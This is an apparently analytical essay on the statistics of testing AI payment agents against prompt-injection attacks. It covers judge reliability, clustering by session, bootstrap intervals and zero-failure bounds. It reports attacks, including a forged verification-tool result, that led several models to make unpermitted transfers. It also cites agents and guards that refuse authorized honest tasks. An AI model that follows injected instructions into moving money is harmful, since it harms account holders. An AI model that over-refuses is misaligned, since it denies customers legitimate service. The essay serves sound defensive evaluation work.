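When one author writes both the attacks and the detector for a security benchmark, the attacks can easily contain clues that make them detectable only in that benchmark. Srivastava and Paul were concerned about this, so they trained a classifier on irrelevant features, such as session length, and confirmed that it couldn't pick out any class of fraud. They also weakened their detectors by known amounts and confirmed that the benchmark ranked the results in the right order.

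These checks make accidental clues less likely, but they don't show that real sellers cheat in the ways the benchmark assumes. With about 30 sessions per class, each detection rate has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points. The poor results make it less likely that the benchmark was designed to favor its creators' own product. Uchibeke also tested a system he had built, but he partly avoided this problem by using contestants' attacks.

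### Reading the tool calls or asking a model

Uchibeke's scorer reads the executed tool calls, but he also had two language models, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Grok 4.6, judge each transcript. Their results show how relying on them could have led to errors.

He measures agreement between the judges with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If *a* is the share of transcripts on which two judges agree, and *c* is the share expected by chance given how often each reports a failure, then kappa is (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*). A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Across 222,400 evaluations, kappa was 0.772. It was 0.991 at Level 1 but only 0.167 at Level 3.

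The judges could have agreed on most transcripts and still produced the Level 3 figure, because kappa can be very low when failures are rare. Only 13 of the 15,969 Level 3 evaluations without the check contained a request. Suppose two judges read 10,000 transcripts and each reports 10 failures, but only 2 of these are the same. They agree on 99.84% of the transcripts, but kappa is about 0.2. They reliably recognize safe runs, but a tester estimating the failure rate mostly needs them to agree on the failures.

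A judge's recall is the share of confirmed failures that it finds. Measured against the tool calls, recall was 99.1% for Grok and 64.4% for Mistral, which missed 3,356 transfers. But these figures are of little use for the main comparison. Mistral's recall and its number of misses imply about 9,400 confirmed transfers in total, and only 140 of them came from Levels 2 to 4. Most of the rest must have come from Level 5 and from Level 1, where the policy permitted the payments.

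False alarms would have been a bigger problem for the headline result. Mistral reported 139 transfers that hadn't happened, about as many as the 140 real unpermitted transfers at Levels 2 to 4. Even Grok's 3 false alarms could have turned a true count of zero into a reported rate above zero. When the true rate is this low, most of the failures a judge reports can be false even if it is wrong only once in a few thousand transcripts. A judge that misses failures makes any upper bound too low.

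Models can also give too much weight to what an agent says. Agent Security Bench counts an attack as successful if the agent makes the harmful tool call, even if it also refuses in words. According to *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026), 5% to 28% of the successful attacks it records include a refusal. Counting these cases as agent failures seems right for payments, since the refusal doesn't reverse the transfer.

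Some failures, such as money-mule transfers, can't be identified from the tool calls, so a person or a model has to interpret the conversation. Pai and Xian plan to have a program check each FraudBench run first and leave only the remaining questions to a model judge. This division makes sense for payment agents generally, because a program can determine whether and where money moved more reliably than a model judge can.

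### How honest customers fare

An agent that refuses every request will never make a bad payment, so a failure rate needs to be reported alongside the number of honest requests that succeed. In *CT0* (2026), a guard model cut successful attacks on AgentDojo from 16 to 4 out of 64, but it also cut completed honest tasks from 23 to 13 out of 32. A bank might reject the guard model because of that loss, but it couldn't see the loss from the attack results alone.

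The 25,370 evaluations with a successful payment behind Uchibeke's check don't measure how often it wrongly stops legitimate payments, because every request came from an attack. For the same reason, he doesn't treat the share of calls the check allowed, 99.27%, as a measure of accuracy. A test with honest customers would include payments that a strict policy might wrongly stop, such as an invoice from a new supplier or a bill slightly above the limit.

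*AGENTBOUNDARY* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) shows that deployers who compare agents only on safety scores can miss large differences in usefulness. It uses matched versions of the same task for many kinds of agents, including one version that looks risky but is authorized and another that looks routine but is forbidden. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3 each scored 99.5% for safety on the forbidden tasks. But GPT-5.5 completed only 28.7% of the risky-looking authorized tasks, while Kimi K3 completed 58.7%, about twice as many. The tasks weren't specific to banking and model judges scored them, so the exact figures may not carry over to payment agents.

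Testers also have to separate wrongful refusals from failures with other causes. Shaw found that the audited benchmark reported many false rejections even for an agent that had no defence to reject anything. Some honest tasks had failed because the files they needed didn't exist. Running the honest tasks with and without the defence gives a fairer measure, because tasks that fail both times don't count against the defence.

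### Counting failures or adding up losses

A failure rate counts a $5 mistake the same as a $2,500 theft. Suppose system A fails once in 1,000 attacks and loses $50 per failure, while system B fails once in 10,000 and loses $2,500. A loses an average of 5 cents per attack and B loses 25 cents, so the system with the lower failure rate loses five times as much.

One analysis in *From Attack Success to Attack Severity* (2026) uses a simpler method, giving double weight to cases with serious consequences, such as monetary or irreversible actions. Nearly every failure by a payment agent would fall into that group, so a deployer would do better to weight each failure by the actual amount, allowing for any money it can recover.

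However, the amounts in simulated banks are a poor guide to real losses. APort Vault's contestants could win with any successful payment, so they had little reason to ask for the largest possible sum. At Level 5 without the check, 3,683 of the 5,362 payments went to the bank's own addresses, where a real bank would have lost nothing. FraudBench lists an amount at risk for each scenario, but Pai and Xian wrote these amounts themselves rather than observing losses.

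Payment size also affects which safeguards are worth having. The median payment in Srivastava and Paul's settlement data was $0.007, so a $1 human review would cost about 143 times as much as the payment itself. They estimate that running their detectors, including reviews and missed fraud, would cost about seven times the value of the payments protected. If the median payment were $5, the cost would fall to 22% of that value. A deployer handling tiny payments might sensibly accept a failure rate that would ruin a company paying invoices.

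Average losses are also harder to estimate than failure rates, because one large theft can dominate them. If 139 of 140 failures cost $10 each and the last costs $2,500, the average is about $28, compared with $10 without the large theft. A deployer can avoid using the average by assuming that every failure costs the maximum. That maximum is the largest payment the policy allows if there is a working check, but it may be the whole account balance if there isn't.

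## How many independent trials a replayed attack set contains

After deciding what counts as a failure, a tester has to decide how many trials to divide the failures by. In a replayed test, counting every evaluation as a trial overstates how much the tester has learned. In APort Vault, one attack can produce 28 evaluations without the payment check, because Uchibeke sent the attacks to 14 models in both single-turn and multi-turn form. Suppose a contestant invents a fake refund notice that gets six of the models to pay a thief. The tester records six failures, but they all come from one person's trick and would be missing from the data if that person hadn't entered the contest.

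### What varies from one evaluation to the next

The result of a replay depends partly on the contestant, since some people are more skilled or inventive than others. It also depends on the model that receives the attack and on the attack itself, since one contestant's twelve attempts differ in wording. The same model can also respond differently to the same attack on a second run.

Collecting more of one kind of data doesn't reduce the uncertainty from other kinds. Replaying the attacks on 14 more models would double the number of evaluations and show how much models differ, but the attacks would still come from the same contestants. The 14 models already tested aren't fully independent either, because they come from only eight developers, and models from the same developer may share training data and methods. The UK's AI Security Institute says analysts often overlook this kind of structure,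 in which questions are run repeatedly and several models attempt the same tasks.

How much each source of variation matters depends on which failure rate is being estimated. NIST, the US standards institute that houses CAISI, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy in its 2026 report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the exact questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is its performance on the wider range of similar questions. For APort Vault, benchmark accuracy would correspond to the failure rate on these 4,371 attacks, and generalized accuracy to the failure rate on attacks that similar contestants might write.

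A bank that reruns the same attacks after each software update, to check that nothing has got worse, can treat the attacks as fixed and account only for the model's randomness. To estimate how its agent will do against the next group of attackers, the bank also has to account for chance in who entered the contest.

### 140 failures from 24 sessions

The 140 unpermitted transfers that Uchibeke reported at Levels 2 to 4 came from 24 of the 790 sessions at those levels. One session produced 67 of them, and ten sessions produced 90%. The failure rate therefore depends heavily on whether the tester counts transfers or sessions.

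| What the tester counts | With an unpermitted transfer | Share | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 140 of 76,842 | 0.18% | How often did one replay of one attack on one model fail? |
| Attacks (multi-turn replays only) | 73 of 2,809 | 2.6% | How many attacks worked on at least one model? |
| Sessions | 24 of 790 | 3.0% | How many sessions contained anything that worked on at least one model? |
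| Models | 9 of 14 | 64% | How many models failed at least once? |

The 0.18% gives more weight to contestants who sent many attacks. It is the right figure for an attack picked at random from the collection and sent to one of these models at random. The 3.0% gives every session equal weight, but testing more models could raise it even if the contestants were no more skilled.

A deployer usually runs one model, so it would want to know how many sessions contained an attack that worked on that model. The published totals allow a rough estimate for the average model. Each of the 24 sessions contained an attack that worked on at least one model, so at least 24 of the 11,060 pairings of session and model included a failure. The session with 67 failures accounts for at most nine of these pairings, because the other five models never failed. The remaining 73 failures add at most 73 pairings, for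 a maximum of 82. The average model therefore failed in between 0.2% and 0.7% of sessions.

The average session supplied about 97 evaluations. The 140 failures were concentrated in 24 sessions. If they had fallen at random among sessions of equal size, about 128 sessions would have had at least one. Failures were less concentrated at Level 5, where the prompt told the model to call the transfer tool. There, 5,362 failures came from 130 of 210 sessions, though 14 sessions produced half of them.

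### What 76,842 evaluations are worth

The standard error of a failure rate measures how much the rate would typically vary if the tester could repeat the whole study. If all the evaluations were independent, the standard error would be √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*), where *r* is the failure rate and *n* is the number of evaluations. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a different formula when results come in related groups, or clusters. With sessions as the clusters, it is equivalent to:

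SE = (1/*n*) × √ Σ (*f* − *m* × *r*)²

Here *f* is the number of failures in a session, *m* is the number of evaluations in it, and the sum runs over all sessions. Each term is the squared difference between a session's failures and the number it would have had at the overall rate. Because of the squaring, the sum is larger when the same number of failures falls in fewer sessions. When failures are rare, six failures in six different sessions add about 6 to the sum, while six in one session add about 36.

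In Miller's tests on Anthropic models, the clustered standard error was 1.9 times the ordinary one for a mathematics test that asks the same questions in several languages, and 3.05 times for a reading test with several questions about each passage. Squaring these ratios gives the design effect, the factor by which dependence between trials inflates the variance of the estimated rate. It was about 3.5 for the mathematics test and 9.3 for the reading test.

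Uchibeke doesn't report a design effect for the unpermitted transfers, but his counts are enough for a rough calculation:

1. If the evaluations were independent, the variance of the number of failures would be *n* × *r* × (1 − *r*). When failures are rare, this is almost the same as the number of failures, so it is about 140.
2. With sessions as clusters, the variance is the sum of (*f* − *m* × *r*)². The average session would have only 0.18 failures at the overall rate, so *m* × *r* is small and the sum is close to the sum of *f*².
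3. The largest session alone adds 67², or 4,489. Dividing by 140 gives a design effect of about 32.
4. Dividing 76,842 by 32 gives about 2,400. For estimating this failure rate, the evaluations therefore carry about as much information as 2,400 independent ones.

Even 2,400 is too high, because the other 23 sessions also add to the sum. If ten sessions produced 126 of the failures, the remaining 14 must have produced one each. The published counts don't show how the second to tenth sessions shared their 59 failures. Depending on the split, the design effect is about 35 to 51, equivalent to 1,500 to 2,200 independent evaluations.

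The approximation in the second step makes the design effect slightly too large. If the largest session contained 50 attacks, and so 1,400 evaluations, it would be expected to have 2.6 failures at the overall rate. Accounting for those failures would reduce the session's contribution from 32 to about 30.

An ordinary 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would run from 0.15% to 0.21%. An interval based on the clustered standard error runs from about zero to about 0.4%. Its lower end may be slightly negative, which is impossible for a rate, so the formula is unreliable here.

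Standard errors like Miller's rely on the central limit theorem, the result that averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve. In simulations with up to 100 data points, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that intervals based on the theorem missed the true value too often, and that clustering the standard errors didn't solve the problem. APort Vault has 790 sessions, but it is a small dataset for this purpose because only 24 sessions contain any failures, and one of those contains almost half of all the failures.

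For a simple proportion, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, an older formula that never gives a negative limit. For 24 of 790 sessions, it gives a range of about 2% to 4.5%. Relative to its rate, this interval is much narrower than the clustered interval for evaluations, because a session with 67 failures counts the same as a session with one. It still assumes that the sessions are independent.

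Another option is the mixed model that NIST recommends, which estimates how much of the variation lies between questions and how much between repeated runs of the same question. It can distinguish tests with similar average scores. The models NIST examined scored about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning questions, but they answered individual questions more consistently in one set than in the other. However, the mixed model needs more assumptions than Miller's formula, and with so few failing sessions in APort Vault, its estimates could depend heavily on those assumptions.

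### Resampling whole sessions

Uchibeke uses a bootstrap, which imitates repeating the contest by drawing new samples from the data he already has. For the request rate at Levels 2 to 4, the procedure works like this:

1. List the 790 sessions, keeping each session's evaluations together.
2. Draw 790 sessions at random, returning each one to the list after drawing it. About 37% of the sessions won't appear in the new sample, and others will appear two or more times.
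3. Calculate the request rate from all the evaluations in the sampled sessions.
4. Repeat the second and third steps 1,500 times.
5. Sort the 1,500 rates and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The remaining range is the 95% interval.

The request rate without the check was 37.1%, with a bootstrap interval of 25.7% to 48.8%. Treating every evaluation as independent would have given an interval of 36.8% to 37.5%. The bootstrap interval is about as wide as the interval from 67 independent evaluations.

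Much of that width probably comes from the mix of levels. Models requested a transfer in 79.4% of Level 4 evaluations, but in 3.0% at Level 2 and 0.1% at Level 3. Level 4 makes up 46% of the evaluations. If its share happened to be 60% in a bootstrap sample, the request rate would be about 48%, even if no model behaved differently. The interval is therefore a poor measure of how uncertain the models' behaviour is at any one level. Uchibeke always reports the combined rate with the separate rates for each level, which are much more useful to a deployer.

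The bootstrap also shows how much one session contributes to the count of 140. That session is missing from about 37% of the samples, where the failure rate would typically be around 0.10%. It appears twice in about 18% of the samples, where the rate would be around 0.27%.

Dependence within sessions matters much less when a tester compares the same attacks in two conditions. Across the matched pairs, models requested transfers 0.084 percentage points more often with the check than without it, with a session-based interval from −0.020 to 0.189. Treating the pairs as independent would have made this interval only about 5% narrower. It is about 0.21 points wide, compared with 23 points for the interval around the request rate itself. A persuasive contestant raises the request rate in both conditions, so the effect mostly cancels when the tester subtracts one rate from the other. Miller recommends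 paired comparisons for the same reason. APort Vault is therefore far better for testing whether the check had an effect than for estimating how often attackers succeed.

### One technique in eight sessions

Counting sessions treats two contestants who use the same trick as two independent discoveries. In APort Vault, 103 Level 2 attempts from eight sessions used the same trick, forging a result from the bank's verification tool. These attempts account for 112 of the 140 failures, including 111 of the 113 in multi-turn replays at that level.

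Only 28 failures came from other attacks, so at least 39 of the 67 failures in the largest session must belong to this group. If the eight sessions form one cluster, the design effect is at least 112²/140, or about 90, and the 76,842 evaluations are equivalent to about 860 independent ones. Without the 103 attempts, the failure rate would have been 0.04% instead of 0.18%, so a contest with the same bank and models could have produced that lower rate if nobody had thought of this technique.

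Comparisons between models depend just as much on this technique. Seven of the nine models that made an unpermitted transfer did so in response to it: both DeepSeek models, GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8 Max. A ranking of the 14 models by unpermitted transfers would mostly show how they responded to one kind of forged text.

It isn't clear why the eight sessions used the same technique. One person may have played several sessions, contestants may have shared the idea, or they may have found it independently, since they all faced the same bank. If they found it independently, the sessions are separate evidence that attackers tend to find this technique, and merging them would lose that information.

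Gray Swan's competition offers some evidence about how often attacks that share a technique also share an author. Dziemian and colleagues grouped successful attacks with nearly the same wording and examined the five main groups. Four of these, including the largest, were each written by a single participant. The largest had 63 attacks, which worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Nine people wrote the attacks in the fifth group. Clustering by person would have kept each of the first four groups together but split the fifth among nine clusters.

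Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates but left in attempts that share a strategy, because they couldn't settle how to handle them. They report a success rate of 4.82% for attacks on tool-using agents, with a 95% interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. About 90,000 independent attempts would give an interval that narrow, but only 464 people took part in the whole competition. The uncertainty about a new group's success rate is probably much larger.

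Clustering by technique also has problems. Someone has to decide which attacks share a technique, and a tester who decides after seeing the results can choose the grouping that gives the preferred answer. Uchibeke's pattern-matching rules avoid that choice, but their categories are very broad. Two attacks that claim authority, for example, may have little else in common. There are also only ten categories, too few for a reliable clustered standard error.

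Sessions are the better default because the tester can define them before seeing any results. But if several sessions used nearly identical text, the tester should recalculate the interval with those sessions merged and report both versions.

### Attacks that worked on several models

If the same attacks worked on every model, the 14 models would provide little more information than one. In single-turn replays at Levels 2 to 4, ten attacks produced an unpermitted transfer, each on only one model. The table shows how many models each successful attack worked on in multi-turn replays.

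| Models beaten | Attacks |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33 |
| 2 | 28 |
| 3 | 8 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 |

No attack worked on more than five of the 14 models. Uchibeke concludes that a deployer could probably escape a known attack by changing models but would gain no general protection. The first claim fits the data, but the second is harder to judge. Five models recorded no unpermitted transfers, which could mean they resist attacks better in general, but so few attacks succeeded that these zeros may be weak evidence of how the models would handle a new technique.

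The overlap between models is limited, but their results are not independent. When a multi-turn replay succeeded, the same attack also worked on an average of 9.5% of the other 13 models. Models failed in only 0.35% of all multi-turn replays at these levels, so an attack that had worked on one model was about 27 times as likely to work on another as an attack picked at random. Most of this overlap probably comes from the forged tool output, since at least 54 of the 73 successful attacks used it.

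Successful attacks carried over to other models much more easily in Gray Swan's competition, where attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked at least 44% of the time on each of the other models. The two collections differ in how people refined the attacks. Gray Swan's participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for another. In APort Vault, the check was running during the live contest, so an attack that led to an unpermitted transfer in the replays had probably failed when its author tried it, and contestants had no reason to improve it.

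The overlap also depends on which event the tester counts as a failure. If the tester counted transfer requests at Level 4, the 14 models would look almost the same, because most attacks at that level led all of them to request a transfer.

### Running the same attack again

Uchibeke ran each attack only once per model and setup, and the repeats he planned for some attacks aren't in the release. A recorded failure could therefore come from an attack that always works on that model or from one that works once in 50 tries.

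The 140 failures could come from 140 combinations of attack and model that fail every time, or from 1,400 combinations that each fail one time in ten. A second full replay would produce about 140 failures in either case, but they would be the same 140 in the first case, and only about 14 would be repeats in the second. A persistent attacker would have ten times as many combinations to exploit in the second case, though each would take more tries.

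The check can't influence a model until the model requests a transfer, so the two runs in a matched pair are effectively repeats up to the first request. The model requested a transfer in one run but not the other in only 1.8% of the pairs. If every run had independently had a 37% chance of a request, about 47% of the pairs would have disagreed. Whether a model requests a transfer is therefore quite stable from run to run, and randomness within the model accounts for only about 4% of the total variance.

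Unpermitted transfers may be less stable, because a disagreement rate of 1.8% is small beside a request rate of 37% but ten times the rate of unpermitted transfers. The released data includes the models' tool calls, so a researcher could count how often, for the 105 unpermitted transfers in the matched runs, the same model also tried to pay a forbidden recipient in the paired run with the check. That would give a first estimate of how repeatable these failures are.

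A model's temperature setting controls how randomly it picks its words. Miller advises against lowering it just to get steadier results, because this changes the behaviour the tester is trying to measure. Suppose a model's first word decides whether it pays, and the word that leads to a payment has a 30% chance. At zero temperature the model always picks the most likely word, so it would never pay, and the tester would record a perfect score for an agent that otherwise pays in three conversations out of ten. The contest used lower temperatures at higher levels, from 0.8 at Level 1 to 0.1 at Level 5, and Uchibeke kept the same settings in the replays.

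Repeated runs make it possible to measure consistency directly. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, tested customer-service agents for a shop and an airline and proposed a measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all *k* independent attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. An older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of the *k* attempts succeeds. If an agent has succeeded in *c* of *n* attempts at a task, the estimates for that task are:

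- pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)
- pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. The first estimate is the share of those choices that contain only successes. For a payment agent under attack, success would mean not making a bad payment. Suppose a tester runs one attack 20 times and the agent makes one bad payment. Then pass^1 is 95%, but pass^5 is C(19, 5)/C(20, 5), or 75%. An attacker who repeats the attack five times has a 25% chance of getting paid at least once. With only one run per attack, a tester can't estimate pass^*k* for any *k* above 1.

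In the shop tasks, GPT-4o succeeded about 61% of the time on a single attempt and about 25% of the time on all eight attempts. If every task had been equally hard, the second figure would have been about 2%. It was much higher because the agent could do some tasks reliably and others hardly ever, a difference that the 61% average doesn't show.

Newer models show the same gap. In *E-Bench* (2026), a test of whether agents can make exact changes in simulated software products, Kimi K3 succeeded at least once in three attempts on 87.6% of the tasks and all three times on 58.8%, so the result depended on the attempt for 28.8% of the tasks. These were ordinary tasks rather than attacks, so the figures can't be used to estimate a payment agent's failure rate. They do suggest that a single run can misclassify many tasks with a model that Uchibeke also tested.

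Dziemian and colleagues found it impractical to run every attack in their competition more than once per model, but they say several runs with a bootstrap would give more stable results. A tester could repeat only a subset, such as the 73 successful multi-turn attacks and 73 others chosen at random. Running each of these 20 times on all 14 models would take 40,880 evaluations, less than a fifth of the number Uchibeke completed. The random attacks are needed because some attacks that failed the first time may occasionally work, and rerunning only the successful ones would miss them.

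The 20 runs of one attack on one model form their own cluster, so the analysis must not count them as 20 independent trials. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for analysing model tests, can group them automatically. Repeats also don't add contestants. Randomness within the model accounts for about 4% of the variance in the request rate, so even unlimited repeats would barely narrow the interval. A tester who wants a better estimate of that rate should spend the money on recruiting new attackers.

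## What zero observed failures show

After a tester has decided which events count as failures and which trials are independent, the test may produce no failures. An upper bound then shows how high the true failure rate could still be.

### From a clean test to an upper bound

If each independent trial fails with probability *p*, the chance that *n* trials all avoid failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

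(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The hypothetical tester's first batch of 200 runs had two failures, which gives an upper bound of about 3.1% on the failure rate. The second batch of 200 had none, which gives an upper bound of 1.49%. The observed rate fell from 1% to 0%, but the bound fell only by about half.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, or about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the bound is close to 3/*n*. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. Above 30 trials, it matches the exact formula to the nearest percentage point. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, credit the rule to Hanley, who set it out with Lippman-Hand in the 1983 medical paper *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* They advise surgeons to remember it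 when someone reports a complication rate of zero.

The exact formula is the zero-failure case of a method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. Their interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so the upper end solves (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.025 and comes to about 3.7/*n*. Exact intervals are wider than approximate ones, but according to *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013), some regulators require them because their coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true rate, never falls below the stated level.

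StatPages' *Exact Binomial and Poisson Confidence Intervals* advises that testers must choose between a one-sided and a two-sided interval before seeing the data. If a tester reports two-sided intervals when there are failures but switches to the one-sided bound of 3/*n* when there are none, the reported interval will miss a true rate just above 3/*n* about 6% of the time instead of 5%. Uchibeke does roughly this in APort Vault, giving two-sided intervals for most rates and one-sided bounds for zeros. The difference is small, but a strict reader could replace his one-sided bound of 0.38% with the two-sided bound of 0.47%.

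### APort Vault's two bounds

Uchibeke reports these bounds for the runs with the check, none of which contained an unpermitted transfer:

| Trials counted | Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations, Levels 2 to 4 | 69,297 | 0.0043% |
| Sessions, Levels 2 to 4 | 790 | 0.38% |
| Sessions, Level 5 | 210 | 1.43% |

He prefers the session figure, 0.38%, because evaluations from the same session aren't independent. It bounds the share of sessions that contain any failure, but he calls it a "session-clustered upper bound", which sounds like a wider interval for the failure rate per evaluation.

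With the check running, sessions at Levels 2 to 4 averaged about 88 evaluations, and a single unpermitted transfer would make a session a failure. Suppose 0.38% of sessions fail, or 3 in 790. If each of the three had one unpermitted transfer, the failure rate per evaluation would be 0.0043%. If the three were of average size and every evaluation in them produced an unpermitted transfer, that rate would be 0.38%. The two cases can't be told apart from the session bound alone, although the second has 88 times as many unpermitted transfers.

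The runs without the check suggest a figure in between. Their 24 failing sessions averaged 5.8 unpermitted transfers. Three such sessions would produce about 17 bad evaluations in 69,297, or 0.025%. But this assumes that failures with the check in place would cluster the same way. A bug in the check might instead affect every attack that named a certain recipient.

The session bound is less sensitive to doubts about which sessions are independent. If the eight sessions with a forged verification result were counted as one, 783 sessions would remain and the bound would still be 0.38%. The bound also applies to each model individually, because a session counted as clean only if none of its completed runs failed on any model. However, three models lacked some or all of their multi-turn runs with the check.

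### Error bars that vanish at zero

When the observed failure rate is zero, the ordinary standard error is also zero, so the 95% interval runs from 0% to 0%. The session bootstrap gives the same interval, because if all 790 sessions are clean, every resample is clean too, and all 1,500 resampled rates are zero. Both methods give this interval whether the test has 20 clean evaluations or 69,297.

In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues with 100 data points, 95% intervals based on the normal approximation contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap also fell short, while the Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian interval did well. The true rates were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, so few were near zero, which made this test easier than estimating how often payment agents fail.

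*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) used 12 fixed rates between 2% and 98%, with samples of up to 100. The table shows the actual coverage of methods designed for 95% coverage.

| Method | Average coverage | Worst coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 82.6% | 16.6% |
| Bootstrap | 82.5% | 16.6% |
| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% |
| Jeffreys (Bayesian) | 95.6% | 89.0% |
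| Clopper–Pearson (exact) | 97.6% | 95.0% |

Zero-width intervals probably explain the worst results. With ten trials and a true rate of 2%, for example, 82% of datasets contain no events. For all of these, the normal approximation and the bootstrap both give an interval from 0% to 0%, which misses the true rate. The gap was narrower on small samples from real benchmark results, where coverage was 90.6% for the normal approximation and 95.8% for Wilson. Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items and recommends Wilson for pass-or-fail results.

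### Bounds that begin with a prior

Unlike an exact bound, a Bayesian bound gives the probability that a particular agent's failure rate is low. But the tester has to supply a prior, which describes how plausible each rate seemed before the test. The tester then updates the prior with the test results to get a posterior, and the bound is the rate with 95% of the posterior probability below it.

Under a uniform prior, every rate from 0% to 100% is equally plausible. After *n* clean trials, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/(*n* + 1)), which is the exact formula with one extra trial. The Jeffreys prior, also common among testers who claim no particular knowledge, puts more weight on rates near 0% and 100%. After *n* clean trials, its posterior is a beta distribution with parameters 1/2 and *n* + 1/2, following the formula in Brainder's *Confidence intervals for Bernoulli trials*. This table compares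 the methods for 790 clean sessions.

| Method | Approximate formula | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, one-sided | 3.0/*n* | 0.38% |
| Exact, two-sided | 3.7/*n* | 0.47% |
| Wilson, two-sided | 3.8/*n* | 0.48% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior, one-sided | 3.0/*n* | 0.38% |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior, one-sided | 1.9/*n* | 0.24% |

The two Bayesian bounds differ by more than a third, even though both priors are supposed to express ignorance. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that testers should therefore use a prior based on what they know. For a payment check, that could include a review of its code and the record of similar software. Such a prior makes sense for a bank's internal decisions but is harder to use in a vendor's published result, because a sceptical customer may not share it.

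The same paper warns against using an upper bound as a cautious estimate in later calculations. In a medical example from *The First Positive*, there were no false positives in 13,000. The upper bound on the false-positive rate implied that only 1.7% of positive results would be correct, while a rate of zero, which fits the data just as well, implied that all of them would be. Similarly, if a bank expected a million hostile evaluations, multiplying by the upper bound of 0.0043% would give 43 thefts. That figure is a worst case rather than a forecast, because the test is equally compatible with none.

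*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several rule-of-three bounds makes the result too pessimistic. Suppose a bank runs two agents and each has 790 clean sessions. Each agent's bound is 0.38%, so adding them gives 0.76%. But the chance that both tests come out clean depends on the sum of the two failure rates, and it falls to 5% when that sum reaches just 0.38%. Comparing bounds can also mislead. An agent with 3,000 clean sessions has a bound of 0.1% and one with 300 has a bound of 1%, but only because the tests differ in size.

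### Structural and empirical zeros

Uchibeke calls the absence of observed failures at Level 5 structural, because the policy there permits no payments. He treats the absence of failures at Levels 2 to 4 as the measured effect of the check.

The distinction is useful, but the zero at Levels 2 to 4 is also largely structural, because the check denies the same payments that the scorer counts as failures. A failure could occur only if the check malfunctioned, the policy file was wrong or a payment bypassed the check. The 0.38% bound therefore applies to how often such faults might appear under this traffic, and is little evidence of how well the attackers argued.

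Such faults had few chances to show up. Only 148 of the models' calls named a forbidden recipient, about one for every 468 evaluations. If those calls were independent, zero errors in 148 would give an upper bound of 2.0% on the share of forbidden requests that the check lets through. Multiplying that by one in 468 gives an upper bound of 0.0043% on the failure rate per evaluation. This bound is small mainly because the models rarely tried to pay forbidden recipients. If a thief's attacks produced such a request in 10% of evaluations, the upper bound would rise to 0.2%.

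Even 148 may be too high a count of independent trials. The check follows fixed rules, so denying one forbidden address 50 times provides no more evidence about the rules than denying it once. The number of different recipients would better measure how thoroughly the replays tested the rules.

A tester could examine the check much more thoroughly by sending requests to it directly, without a language model. These could include addresses with extra spaces, lookalike letters from another alphabet, missing fields and two recipients in one call. Uchibeke acknowledges that his collection contains few such attacks. At the median decision time of 53 milliseconds he measured in March, 30,000 requests would take under half an hour. These tests would be better evidence for a structural zero than another contest. Testers could also review the code and try to reach the transfer tool by another route.

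The local copy of the check agreed with the hosted version on all 100 sampled cases. If that sample was random, the rule of three means the two versions could still disagree on up to 3% of cases.

### Failures that the scorer misses

The simple bound assumes that the scorer detects every failure. If it detects only a share *s* of them, the chance of a recorded failure in each trial is *p* × *s*, and the bound becomes about 3/(*n* × *s*). One of the two AI judges in APort Vault detected 64.4% of confirmed failures. If a tester had used only that judge and recorded no failures in 790 sessions, the bound would have been 0.38% divided by 0.644, or 0.59%.

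The main result doesn't need this correction, because the scorer reads the tool calls directly. The scorer can also detect unpermitted transfers, since it found 140 in the runs without the check. A tester who has to use a model judge could test the judge in a similar way, by mixing in transcripts with known failures and counting how many it finds.

The corrected figure is approximate because most of the transfers behind the 64.4% apparently came from Levels 1 and 5, and the judge may have found a different share at Levels 2 to 4. The correction could also be too large for sessions. If a session had six failures and the judge's misses were independent, the judge would miss all six only about 0.2% of the time.

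No correction works for a kind of failure that the scorer can't detect. Uchibeke's scorer doesn't count payments above the policy's limit if the recipient is approved, so *s* is zero for those payments and the formula gives no bound.

### Five models with no failures

Without the check, five of the 14 models made no unpermitted transfers at Levels 2 to 4. Nothing in the software forced this result, so these zeros are empirical. As Uchibeke acknowledges, they are also the best argument against buying a check, because a deployer might choose one of those five models instead.

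The rule of three's upper bound for each of these models, 0.38% of sessions, is unreliable if a deployer picks the model because it scored zero, since the results then determine which bound is reported. If all 14 models had a true failure rate of 0.38% of sessions, each would have a 5% chance of showing no failures in its test. If the tests were also independent, there would be a 51% chance that at least one model showed none. The deployer would pick that model and report a bound equal to its true rate. If the true rates were slightly higher, the deployer would report a bound that was too low almost half the time.

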